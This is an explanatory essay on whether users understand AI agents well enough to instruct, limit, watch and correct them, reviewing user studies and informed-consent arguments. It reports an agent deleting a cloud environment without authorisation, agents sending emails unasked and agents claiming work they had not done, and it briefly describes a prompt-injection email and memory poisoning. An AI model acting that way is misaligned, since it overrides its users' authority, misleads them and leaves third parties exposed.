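# Whether users understand an AI agent well enough to instruct and correct it

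## What an AI agent does and what is left to its user

An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal someone has given it and carries them out with tools. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. When software connects it to a mailbox, a web browser or a payment system, its text can trigger actions there, so a system that drafts an email can also send it. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from conventional automation by who decides the steps. Conventional automation follows a fixed script, while an agent decides for itself how to reach the result. Codex and Claude Code are agents for programmers. Manus and Claude Cowork do office work and everyday tasks such as planning a holiday.

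The user is the person who gives the agent its task and on whose behalf it acts. Users direct work that they do not do themselves and mostly do not see.

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper at a small firm of kitchen fitters gives an agent access to the firm's mailbox, her calendar and the firm's payment account. She types, "Pay the supplier bills that are due and chase the customers who haven't paid us." The job normally takes most of her Friday, and she relies on knowledge that isn't in any file. She knows that one supplier tends to send the same bill twice, and that one late customer, the owner's oldest client, has promised over the phone to pay at the end of the month.

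### The working loop

Her sentence starts a loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this loop in detail for Codex, which his employer, OpenAI, makes. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat the loop as what makes a system an agent.

First, software around the model, called the harness, gathers the text that the model will work from, called the context. The bookkeeper's sentence is only the last item in the context. In Codex, the context also includes general instructions from the developer, a list of tools with descriptions, rules on when to ask for approval, the user's standing instructions from settings files, and a note of the folder the agent is working in. Each item has a rank that indicates how much weight it should have. From highest to lowest, the ranks are system,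 developer, user and assistant (the model's own earlier messages), so what the user types ranks third.

The model then runs on this context and produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for unpaid bills. The model cannot carry out the search itself, so the harness checks the request against its rules and then carries it out, refuses it or stops to ask the user. The harness adds the result, such as a list of forty emails or an error message, to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. In later runs it may request an attachment, then a payment for the amount in the attachment, then the next bill. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message from the user before the loop ends.

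Words such as "chooses" and "plans" are shorthand here. Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans" when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. They make no claim about whether the agent has human-like understanding or intent.

An agent's final message describes its work, and is easy to mistake for the work itself. As Bolin points out, the main output of a programming agent is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. For the bookkeeper, it is the money that has left the account and the emails that have reached customers. If the agent writes "I've paid the six bills due this week", she has to check the bank account to find out whether that is true, because the message is just more text from the model.

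### Context, memory and reach

The context has a maximum length, called the context window, and a long job fills it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the full record with a shorter one. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a comparison of agent systems for the United Nations University, found much the same method in harnesses that different teams had built independently. The harness first clears old tool results, then a model summarises what remains.

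Either stage can drop a sentence that matters. If the bookkeeper wrote on Monday that one bill should wait for a credit note, and Wednesday's summary leaves that out, her instruction no longer guides the agent. She may not be able to check what was kept, because part of Codex's compacted record is encrypted. Liu lists opaque compaction among the obstacles to a later audit. Harnesses also shorten very large tool results to a preview and store the rest on disk. After searching a mailbox, an agent may therefore have only the top of the list in its context, unless the model requests more.

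The usual remedy for forgetting is memory, which is text that the harness keeps outside the context and loads when a later step or session needs it. Programming agents often keep this text in plain files with names like CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Anyone who edits such a file changes how the agent behaves, without retraining the model. But a mistaken or malicious edit also carries over into later work, a risk that Liu calls memory poisoning.

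A tool appears to the model as a name, a plain-language description and a list of inputs. One of Codex's tools runs commands on the user's computer, so it can do many different things. An agent's reach is everything its tools enable it to read, change, send or spend. Reach depends on the agent's access, whatever its task. The bookkeeper connects the mailbox so that the agent can find bills, but the same connection may let it delete emails or write to the firm's lawyer in her name.

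The limits placed on an agent's access can also cover less than a user would suppose. Codex runs commands inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks they can reach. Bolin explains that the sandbox applies only to Codex's own command tool, so tools the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

Writers disagree about what the harness includes. Liu includes nearly everything between the model and the outside world. Anthropic uses the word only for the instructions and guardrails and counts the tools separately, while Reid and colleagues put tools and memory into a further layer, the scaffold. The wide sense suits users best, since they get all of it as one product. Liu cites WildClawBench, a test that holds the tasks constant and varies the harness, as evidence that changing only the software around the model can change the result of a task. So someone who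 has learned how one product behaves should be cautious about assuming that another product with the same model will behave the same way.

### The other people involved

The bookkeeper shares influence over her agent with its developer and her employer. The developer built it (sometimes one company makes the model and another the harness) and wrote instructions that outrank hers. Her employer, the deploying organisation, decides which accounts to connect and which actions need a human's approval. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, splits the duties similarly. Organisations are to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define the points at which a human must approve. They are also to equip end users, through transparency and training, to take responsibility themselves. In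 a one-person business, the same person has both the organisation's duties and the user's.

The agent's mistakes also affect third parties, here the suppliers and customers, who never chose to use it. They can influence what it does, because their emails enter its context as text, just as the bookkeeper's request did. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a message, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text and monitors for attacks, but it acknowledges that even together these defences don't guarantee protection. An attacker can do more damage when the agent has more access, and the bookkeeper's agent can use a payment account as well as a mailbox.

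### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

Suppose the bookkeeper had only a chatbot and asked it which customers to chase. If it listed the owner's oldest client, she would read the list, remember the phone call and cross him off. An agent with the same misunderstanding would email him a reminder, and she might learn of it when he rang to complain.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, list four properties that set agents apart from chatbots. The user and agent must divide up who decides what and when; the agent acts in an environment as well as writing text; it works in many steps; and the user needs ways to supervise, intervene and recover. Errors can therefore compound from step to step and lead to irreversible actions. As a rough illustration, if each of fifty steps independently has a one per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that all fifty go right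 is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. Real steps are not independent. The agent can improve the odds by reacting to an error message and trying again, but a due date misread at the start will spoil every later step that relies on it.

How much an agent can fix in the loop depends on whether its mistakes show up. Reid and colleagues argue that programming suits agents unusually well because software can check the output and errors surface quickly, and that agents struggle most in fields without such checks, such as law. In the bookkeeper's job, only some mistakes produce errors. A payment to an account number that does not exist will fail, and the failure is added to the context. A reminder to a customer who has already agreed a payment date will go out without an error message, even though sending it was a mistake.

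Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent pauses and asks whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again. This is an easier case because the system flagged the problem and a document contained the answer. Anthropic separates gaps like this one from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle, and it counts getting agents to pursue users' real goals among the harder unsolved problems in the field.

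### The user's four jobs

The user of an AI agent has four jobs. She instructs the agent by telling it what to achieve, respect and avoid. She limits what it may do by setting permissions, which the harness enforces even if the model doesn't follow her instructions. She watches what it does, during the work or afterwards, and she corrects it by stopping it, redirecting it or undoing what it did. Neglecting one job adds to another, since vague instructions leave her more to watch for and careless limits leave her more to undo.

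These jobs were difficult before language models existed. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes two gaps between people and the devices they use. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and what they can express through the controls. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system did and what the person can see and interpret. Norman's refrigerator had both problems. One control was labelled "freezer" and another "fresh food", but the two interacted, so neither worked as labelled. According to the instruction plate, the temperature also needed 24 hours to settle, and after such a delay a person may no longer remember which change produced the result.

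The bookkeeper can state her goal in plain language, as she would to a colleague, but this does not fully close the first gulf, because a colleague would know about the duplicate bills. Her instruction also leaves open whether "due" means today or by Friday, and whether "chase" means sending a polite note or a final demand. She may not realise this, and the agent may settle both questions without asking. The second gulf has arguably widened, because the results of her one sentence are spread across a sent-mail folder, a bank statement and other firms' ledgers, and some consequences will take weeks to appear.

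One response is to keep users in direct control. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents a debate on this question held at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, a term he coined for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He held that users who can predict a system will take responsibility for what they do with it, and he feared that talk of intelligent agents would erode that responsibility. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab replied that computing had become too large and too changeable for anyone to control directly, and that overloaded people have to delegate, just as she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She thought the two approaches were complementary and named two conditions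 for delegation to work. The user must understand what the agent does and what its limits are, and must be able to take control when they want it.

Neither condition has become easy to meet. When Shome and colleagues watched 31 novices use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, they found that the agents' capabilities did not match what users had in mind. Mistakes can also do more harm now. Maes said in the debate that she had concentrated on tasks where an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that are always right. One of her projects did handle money. The owner of a second-hand CD could tell a selling agent to ask $12, go no lower than $9 and finish within two months, so the owner knew the worst outcome was a sale at $9 or no sale. The bookkeeper cannot limit her risk with one instruction, because her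 agent can pay the wrong bill, offend the wrong client or act on a stranger's email, and she would have to think of each possibility before she could rule it out.

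## What it means to understand an agent

Maes's first condition for delegation was that the user must understand what the agent does and its limits. The condition does not specify what kind of knowledge this requires. Someone can use an agent every day, like it and know a lot about language models, and still not foresee that it will send a reminder to the owner's oldest client.

Understanding an agent well enough to direct it means being able to predict what it will do, where it will act and when it will ask. The bookkeeper understands her agent if she can tell beforehand whether it will pay a bill that arrives twice, whether it will search the archive as well as the inbox, and whether it will check with her before it sends a final demand. She has little need to predict how it will word a polite reminder, since she would accept most wordings. Her predictions matter when a wrong one could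 lead to damage that she would mind or could not easily repair.

The user's four jobs all depend on predicting what the agent might do. The bookkeeper will think to write "don't pay the same bill twice" only if she thinks the agent might do that, and she will check the sent-mail folder only if she thinks something could go wrong there.

An agent may act differently on the same request on different days, so nobody can predict its behavior with certainty. A user can be correct in predicting that it usually asks before acting, and that may be good enough for reminders but not for payments. It also helps her to know when she can't predict what the agent will do, because she can then set a limit or stay and watch, which she would have no reason to do if she were confident but wrong.

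Researchers mostly study this question in terms of mental models, meaning people's working ideas of what a system does and why. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, a good mental model helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system, and know its limits. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies and found that the field has no single agreed meaning for the term and uses diverse methods. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, list methods including interviews, free drawing, card sorting and prediction tests, and note that each rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is. Two studies of "mental models" may therefore have measured different things.

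Some definitions of understanding also fit agents poorly. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) look at whether people know how to use a tool, when to use it and what it can do. That may be enough for software that waits for each command, but an agent's user also needs to anticipate what it will do without being specifically asked.

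### Trust, familiarity and knowledge of the task

Trust is a willingness to rely on the agent, and a user can have it without understanding the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners. One programmer trusted the tool but said "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Others trusted their agents because their employer had put safeguards around them, which is a reasonable ground for trust but gives them little idea of what the agent will do within those safeguards. A user can also understand an agent without trusting it. For example, someone who knows that an agent invents references can predict its behavior quite well, and for that reason never lets it write a bibliography.

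Spending time with the agent makes a user familiar with it and gives her cases to learn from, provided she looks at them. People tend to look less as the number of cases grows. A third of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permission requests said they had become less careful with the requests over time.

The bookkeeper's knowledge of her own job is easy to mistake for understanding of the agent, because she does the job so well. She knows which supplier sends bills twice, so she would recognise a duplicate payment on the bank statement at once. But she can't tell from her twenty years of bookkeeping whether the agent is likely to make one.

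### Five things to know about an agent

A user first needs to know what the agent can do and how well. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*, had people play a word-guessing game with an AI agent and found that those who won more often had better estimates of its abilities. Good estimates may help people win, or winning may show them more of what the agent can do. If the bookkeeper overrates the agent, she will give it jobs it does badly, and if she underrates it, she will spend her Friday on work it could have done.

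The bookkeeper also has to know what the agent can access. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. This list tells Git, a program that records versions of code, which files to leave out of its records, and programmers often include files containing passwords. If the agent reads them anyway, sensitive data may go to an outside company. The programmer's belief is a sensible guess carried over from Git, which does follow the list. The bookkeeper could similarly assume that an agent connected to find bills can open only messages with bills in them.

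Understanding an agent also includes knowing its typical failures. A user can learn which failures recur in a product and what they look like from outside, though nobody can list everything that might go wrong. An agent may stall without a message, repeat an action that has already failed, or report work that it has not done. The bookkeeper would want to know that an instruction from Monday can drop out of the agent's context by Wednesday, because nothing on her screen will show when this happens.

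What the agent assumes when it hasn't been told is probably the hardest of the five to learn. Every instruction leaves gaps, and an agent fills some and asks about others. A participant in the study by Shome and colleagues described the trouble with facts that seem obvious to a person: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". The bookkeeper has to notice that she left something out before she can predict what the agent will assume. She might learn from a few jobs that her agent reads "due" as "due today", and then she can write the date.

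The last item is the user's own part, which differs from product to product. She needs to know what the agent leaves to her, such as signing in to a website, answering its questions or checking the result, and whether she can interrupt it without losing work. If she and the agent each leave a step to the other, the job can sit unfinished for hours.

Shome and colleagues similarly say that users have to understand how the agent will respond to a request, where it acts, what assumptions it makes, and what risks it takes on their behalf.

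### Knowing what it does and knowing how it works

Functional understanding is knowing what the agent will do in a given situation. Structural understanding is knowing how it works inside. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms slightly differently, with a functional model covering only how to use the system and a structural model also covering how it works. It takes the terms from earlier research by Kulesza and others on a music recommender, in which people who learned how the system worked formed more accurate ideas of it and were happier with its recommendations.

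Structural knowledge can help a user predict what an agent will do, but only if it covers the parts that determine the behaviour in question. A user who knows that the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary can work out that an early instruction might be lost. But an engineer who knows only how language models are built and trained would not be able to say whether her new employer's agent will pay a £5,000 bill without checking first. That depends on the harness's settings, the developer's instructions and the tendencies of the particular model.

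By the definition above, the engineer does not yet understand this agent, though she may well learn it faster than other people. Similarly, one person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues reported knowing some basic principles of machine learning but still needing to understand better what their coding software was doing internally. Gero and colleagues concluded from their game that even people who know the underlying technology must analyse an AI system's behaviour to form an adequate idea of it.

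A secretary who has used an agent for half a year to arrange a director's meetings might know that it asks before moving a meeting with an outside guest, that it will book over lunch, and that it sometimes gets "next Friday" wrong. She writes her instructions accordingly and is rarely surprised. She would say she has no idea how the agent works, but she does understand it, because she can predict what it will do in the cases that matter to her job.

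The secretary's rules of thumb come from six months of meetings and may fail in a new situation, such as when the firm connects the agent to the travel budget. Evidence from driving supports this. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its operating logic were better able to override unsafe behaviour than drivers who only knew how to work the controls. So structural knowledge may help most where users lack experience. The secretary's understanding is sound for meetings, but she would do well to start afresh with travel bookings.

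A third person has correctly predicted for months that his agent will ask before it sends an email to more than ten people. Then the developer updates the model overnight, and in the morning the agent emails four hundred people without asking. The engineer could not have predicted this any better, unless the developer had told her what had changed. He seems to have understood the earlier version of the agent, rather than just having been lucky, because his predictions were right and rested on repeated observation. Understanding then applies to a particular version of a product, and includes knowing that the version can change. Rismani and colleagues make a related point about AI writing systems, which change so quickly through updates and retraining that it is hard to say what a "correct" or "complete" mental model of one would look like.

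### An experiment with planted errors

If structural knowledge helps people foresee trouble, those who have it should also catch more of a system's mistakes. Rismani and colleagues tested this with 48 people and a writing assistant. They chose participants with little experience of such assistants, so that a short video could still shape their ideas of the system. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute video that included the same instructions and also explained how a language model generated the suggestions, how the system filtered them, and how the user's text and instructions affected them.

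Participants then had up to twenty minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions. They expected participants with the structural description to accept fewer of the flawed suggestions and write letters with fewer mistakes.

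In a quiz before the writing began, the structural group understood the system better, averaging 6.1 correct answers out of seven against the functional group's 5.2. But their finished letters contained more errors per word, as counted by Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6 per cent had a planted mistake, against 14.6 per cent in the functional group, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .084). They did accept significantly more faulty suggestions per word of text, at 0.011 against 0.006, or roughly three in a 300-word letter against two. The structural group also rated the assistant easier to use, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

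Rismani and colleagues tentatively suggest that the explanation made the system seem more competent and led people to rely on it too much. Another possible reason is that the longer video told people the system filters its suggestions before showing them, which viewers could easily take to mean that the bad ones were already gone. If so, a true statement led them to a wrong prediction. The researchers also say that the structural group may have paid more attention to the content of a suggestion than to its surface.

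There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect, and perhaps its existence. The experiment was about English grammar, and 16 of the 24 people in the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 in the structural group. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = .073). They did not run that check on the finished letters. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, with 22 per cent faulty acceptances in the functional group and 11 per cent in the structural group. Results from samples of this size can vary a lot by chance. However, the researchers used a one-sided test, and their result for the finished letters would also be significant in a two-sided test, at about p = .025.

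The experiment does not support the idea that explaining how a system works is enough, by itself, to make people better at catching its mistakes. It also does not show that such knowledge is harmful in general, or that people with functional understanding do better. Functional understanding here would have meant knowing how often the suggestions would be wrong and in what way, which neither video taught. Both groups had to learn this as they went along, and to some extent they did. If they had accepted suggestions at random, 40 per cent of those they accepted would have been faulty, and both groups stayed well below that.

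The structural group may have gained something in another of the user's jobs, instructing the agent. They tended to write fuller instructions, such as a request to include particular roles in the letter, while the functional group typed short cues like "use positive language". This difference appeared in only a handful of cases, so it is at most a lead for further research.

The assistant also only suggested text, rather than acting as an agent. Nothing entered the letter until the writer chose it, so every mistake that writers overlooked was in text they had been shown.

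### Novices with two commercial agents

Shome and colleagues studied people who were new to agents that act. They started with marketing, because many users get their first idea of an agent from advertisements. They collected 102 consumer products sold as "AI agents" and sorted them by what the sellers promised, placing many in more than one category. Of these, 87 promised insight (research and recommendations), 33 promised to create things such as slides or websites, and only 31 promised to operate other software on the user's behalf. Users therefore can't reliably tell from the word "agent" whether a product will act or only give advice.

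The researchers then watched their 31 novices use Manus and OpenAI's Operator over video calls. Most participants used chatbots frequently, but none had used an agent before. Each did two of three twenty-minute tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They thought aloud as they worked and answered questions afterwards. The researchers had picked tasks they knew the agents could do, and most participants completed them reasonably well.

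Participants also scored the products on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |

The comparison between the two products is rough because each figure comes from only 9 to 13 people. The high scores are more striking, because the same people often had little idea of what was going on. Shome and colleagues think both the satisfaction and the confusion are real, and add that novelty may have raised the scores. Users can be pleased with an agent they cannot predict, at least for an hour and on an easy task.

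The researchers grouped the difficulties into five barriers. The agents' behaviour did not match users' mental models. The agents presumed trust they had not earned, for example by expecting people to hand over passwords. They did not adapt to the different ways people like to work with someone, and they produced more text than people could take in. Finally, they were poor at judging their own progress and limits.

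The first barrier, which concerns understanding most directly, was that people did not know what a prompt would set off or how much detail it needed. The researchers call the resulting hesitant trial and error "prompt gambling". Some participants wrote long, careful prompts because they believed the first one had to be perfect. Others broke the job into steps and typed only the first step, but the agent treated it as the whole job and went ahead. They had wrongly predicted what the agent would assume. One participant made the opposite mistake, expecting to have to supply source material for the slides, but the agent did the research as well.

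The clearest case of users misunderstanding their own role involved Operator's "Take Over" button. While making slides, Operator repeatedly asked people to take over so that they could sign in to Google Slides and then hand control back. Some thought it wanted them to make the slides themselves. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," said one, who had not yet seen any slides. Both the agent's request and the user's reading of the button's label were reasonable.

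Failures were just as hard to understand. Fourteen of the 31 people met at least one operational error, such as a website that detected a bot and blocked the agent. When this happened, Operator generally froze without showing an error message. Some people did not notice that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or their own ignorance. One person who had watched Manus produce a long stream of progress reports wondered whether hiding them would make it work faster.

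Knowing the task did not always help participants understand the agent, because agents sometimes worked in unfamiliar ways. Participants who knew what good slides look like were surprised when the agent started writing them as code, and one felt shut out of the process. A participant who asked for a talk about bats got a series of photographs with very little text, apparently because the agent assumed the speaker was an expert, which the participant was not.

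OpenAI has folded Operator into ChatGPT Agent, and newer models may not freeze in the same places. Shome and colleagues accept that some of the problems will fade as models improve and users gain experience. They expect the barriers themselves to last, because anyone who hands work to an agent has to delegate, oversee, intervene and recover, however capable the model is. This argument is based on the nature of delegation, not on findings from the sessions, but it makes a good case that users will still need to understand their agents. We can't use it to predict how many users will still misread a request to take over two years from now, and a clearer button label might quickly fix that problem.

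### People who use agents for a living

Salerno and colleagues studied people with far more practice than the novices, who had an hour. They held 18 interviews between June and August 2026, mostly with programmers who used agents such as Claude Code every day, and then surveyed 115 software practitioners.

In the survey, 73.0 per cent said they fully understood how their agents behave, 24.3 per cent said they partly did, and 0.9 per cent said they didn't at all. But almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overestimate their understanding. It is also easier to claim full understanding in a survey than to maintain that claim through a half-hour interview. One interviewee described understanding the agent's output and "only observable things". Several were unsure how the agent decided what to do, when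 it would ask for permission or how it used their data, which are close to the things a user most needs to predict.

In the same survey, 62.6 per cent of the 115 respondents had doubts about whether agents really did what they claimed to be doing. Since 73.0 per cent said they fully understood their agents, at least 41 people, more than a third of the sample, must have given both answers. The two answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone who has learned that an agent's reports are unreliable has learned something true about it and will check. But it is hard to call an understanding full if it doesn't include knowing whether the agent has done the work.

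These practitioners mostly found out what an agent had done by looking at its work. In the survey, 73.9 per cent reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0 per cent read its logs or the reasoning it displayed, and 39.1 per cent used another tool or a second agent to check. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. Another finds it hard to understand what the agent did when only the final result is visible.

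This kind of review shows people what an agent has already done. If they notice patterns, it can help them predict what the agent will do next, but it doesn't replace prediction. One interviewee approved an action with a clear idea of what would follow, and the agent did something else. Another said that when an agent hands parts of a job to other agents, "you can't really perceive" what they are doing or what instructions they have. Programmers can often tolerate this because they can inspect a change to their code before anyone relies on it, whereas the bookkeeper's emails have already been sent by the time she reviews them.

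### Tools, assistants and teams

People who can't see how an agent works reason from something they already know, most often a tool or a human assistant. One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues at first treated the agent more like a tool that needed step-by-step handling, but came to treat it "as if it were an administrative assistant". Some participants used the agent to carry out work, while others wanted a partner to think with, who would confirm their own conclusions.

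A user who thinks of the agent as a tool expects it to do exactly what she says, and to do it the same way each time. This view encourages her to be precise and to feel responsible for the result, as Shneiderman hoped. It fails when the agent fills a gap in her instruction, which a tool would not do. The people who typed only the first step of their task were treating the agent as a tool, but it went ahead as if they had given it the whole task.

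Someone who pictures an assistant will rightly expect initiative. They will probably also expect the agent to remember last week's conversation, to ask when the stakes are high, and to know without being told not to send a final demand to the owner's oldest client. These expectations come from working with people, and an agent may meet some of them and not others. The participant who felt that Operator had handed the job back was judging it as they would a lazy colleague. A user who pictured a tool might have minded less, since people are used to signing in to software.

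Neither picture is reliable enough for users to settle on permanently. It is more useful for them to know which of their predictions come from a picture and which from watching the agent, and to check the ones based on a picture before anything depends on them.

A third picture appears when several agents work together. Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 developers at Microsoft who were early users of multi-agent systems, and found that they thought of the agents as teams, with roles such as assistant or reviewer. The developers also reported that errors spread from one agent to the next and that agents got stuck in unproductive loops. A human reviewer gives some reassurance because a second person with different experience has checked the work. An agent called "reviewer" may well miss the same mistake as the agent it checks if both run on the same model.

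## How much understanding is enough before an agent is put to use

The director's secretary needed six months to learn how her agent handles meetings, and she had to give it the first meeting before she had learned anything. Every user starts with an incomplete understanding. One argument for requiring a minimum understanding is based on what it means to authorise an action, which is to permit someone else to do it on one's behalf.

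1. The user authorises what the agent does.
2. People can authorise only what they can foresee in kind.
3. So the user must be able to foresee the kinds of action the agent may take before handing over the task.

This requirement is modest because the user only has to foresee the agent's actions in kind. The bookkeeper has to foresee that the agent will make payments, write to customers in the firm's name and perhaps read mail unrelated to bills, but not that it will pay £312 to a hinge supplier on Friday morning. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act inside people's online accounts, has a longer list of what the user should know: which agent she is authorising, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, what it may do and which actions need her separate confirmation. She can know all of this without knowing how a language model works.

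Even so, the level of understanding this argument requires may be too high. People let surgeons operate on them, ride in lifts and employ staff whose work they could not do themselves, and this is usually sensible.

### What the user authorises

Users mostly decide what should happen and leave the agent to decide how. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of programming sessions, estimated that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how. Huang's student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026) argues that this is where oversight fails. Users authorise a task, the agent chooses the operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. Someone could approve forty-seven operations without agreeing to their combined result.

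The owner of the kitchen firm authorised his bookkeeper to run the accounts and has never approved individual entries. If she stole from him, nobody would say he had authorised the theft. Similarly, a user authorises an agent to take a range of actions, but the agent can act outside that range. The user still needs some foresight, because she can't set limits to keep the agent within the range if she has no idea where it ends.

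The wording of an instruction doesn't always show which actions the user expects the agent to take. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports on students who used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks. They generally rated its output as successful but were uncomfortable that it had acted without their authorisation, which the study calls delegation regret. This regret was strongest when the agent sent emails. One participant had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a person to review it first. The participant had apparently not pictured the agent sending the email when giving the instruction.

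### Whether authorising requires foresight

Medicine has the most developed thinking about people who authorise what they don't fully understand. The requirement of informed consent replaced an older ethos in which patients trusted that the doctor knew best, a change that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* places in the 20th century. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises the influential account by Beauchamp and Childress, who define informed consent as a person's autonomous authorisation of a treatment or of taking part in research. The person must decide intentionally, with adequate understanding and free from controlling influences.

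An "adequate" understanding is much less than a complete one. Another reference article, also called *Informed Consent*, says that patients need to understand only the material risks, meaning those that a reasonable patient would need to know about to choose between the alternatives. Someone about to have a knee replaced should know about the risk of infection and the weeks on crutches, but doesn't have to know how the surgeon will cut the bone. Knowing the material risks is very close to foresight, so the example of the doctor's patient supports the argument.

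Real patients often fall short of even this standard. Dougherty (2020), as quoted by the University at Buffalo, observes that patients regularly fail to understand basic facts that doctors have disclosed. If valid consent required them to understand those facts, malpractice would be widespread. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the patient hasn't understood everything the doctor ought to disclose. *Advance research directives* describes a more radical proposal, in which consent is a declaration that changes what the other person is allowed to do, and its validity doesn't depend on how much the patient understands. On that view, the bookkeeper who clicks "allow" has authorised the payments whether or not she foresaw them.

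This is a good objection if the argument is about when a click counts as permission. But it doesn't affect the practical reason for foresight. If the agent pays a supplier twice, the money has left the account whatever the click meant, and the bookkeeper could have set a limit beforehand only if she had thought of the possibility. So the argument works better as advice about what a careful person should know before clicking, which is a separate matter from what the law expects of her.

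*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts an AI-enabled washing machine with a chatbot, and argues that people can legitimately defer to a technology when they sufficiently understand what it does and what it cannot do. Lift passengers meet this standard even though they don't know how the brakes work. They can predict nearly everything the lift might do, because it can only go up or down, open its doors or get stuck.

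The range of an agent's actions is much harder to guess. Huang describes Amazon engineers who authorised an agent to help with coding. The agent decided to fix a problem by deleting and recreating a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. The engineers had foreseen that it would write and change code, but, as Huang points out, nobody had authorised it to make a judgement of this kind.

### Who vouches for the agent

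Another reason people can rely on surgeons and lifts without knowing much about them is that someone else has checked them. Medical schools and licensing bodies examine surgeons, inspectors test lifts, and an employer can call a candidate's last boss. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, patients' trust in clinicians is based on the clinicians' training and experience and on the systems of knowledge behind them.

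Fewer people vouch for the safety of agents than for that of lifts. Huang cites the MIT AI Agent Index, which examined 30 leading agents and found no disclosed internal safety evaluations for 25 and no third-party testing for 23. A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly and published nothing, but users can't rely on results they haven't seen. If outside testing of agents became as routine as lift inspection, users would need to know less to use them safely.

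Even very good testing would miss some of what matters. An inspector could certify that an agent almost never pays the wrong account, but no inspector would know that the owner's oldest client has promised to pay at the end of the month. A surgeon deals with this kind of gap by talking to the patient. *Not someone, but something* (2025), an essay on medical AI, argues that people can trust a surgeon without understanding every detail of the procedure, but they need to be able to ask questions, get answers that make sense and challenge decisions. An agent can also answer questions, but its answers may not match what it has done or will do.

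An agent can also ask for permission as it works, so the user doesn't have to foresee everything at the start. This only helps if she thinks about each request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company claims in its policy.

The argument still supports the narrower claim that, before handing over a task, the user should be able to foresee the kinds of action that could do serious damage, unless someone or something else reliably prevents those actions.

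### A rough calculation

How much this demands depends on the job. A simple calculation shows why; its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no study.

Let B be the benefit of handing over one job, p the chance that the agent takes a harmful action while doing it, and L the loss if nobody stops that action. Let s be the share of harmful actions that safeguards such as a spending limit would stop, and d the share of the remaining ones that the user would catch in time. On average, handing over the job pays if

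B > p(1 − s)(1 − d)L

The right-hand side is the expected loss. The user's understanding affects d, because a user who can predict where the agent tends to go wrong knows where to look and when to step in.

Suppose handing a job to an agent saves a user $20 worth of time, the chance of a harmful action is 2 per cent, the loss would be $5,000 and safeguards stop half of all harmful actions. If she caught none of the rest, her expected loss would be 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50, which is more than the $20 she saves. To bring it down to $20, she has to catch at least 60 per cent of the harmful actions that get past the safeguards. If a backup reduced the loss to $500, her expected loss would be only $5 even if she caught nothing, so she could hand over the job without understanding the agent at all.

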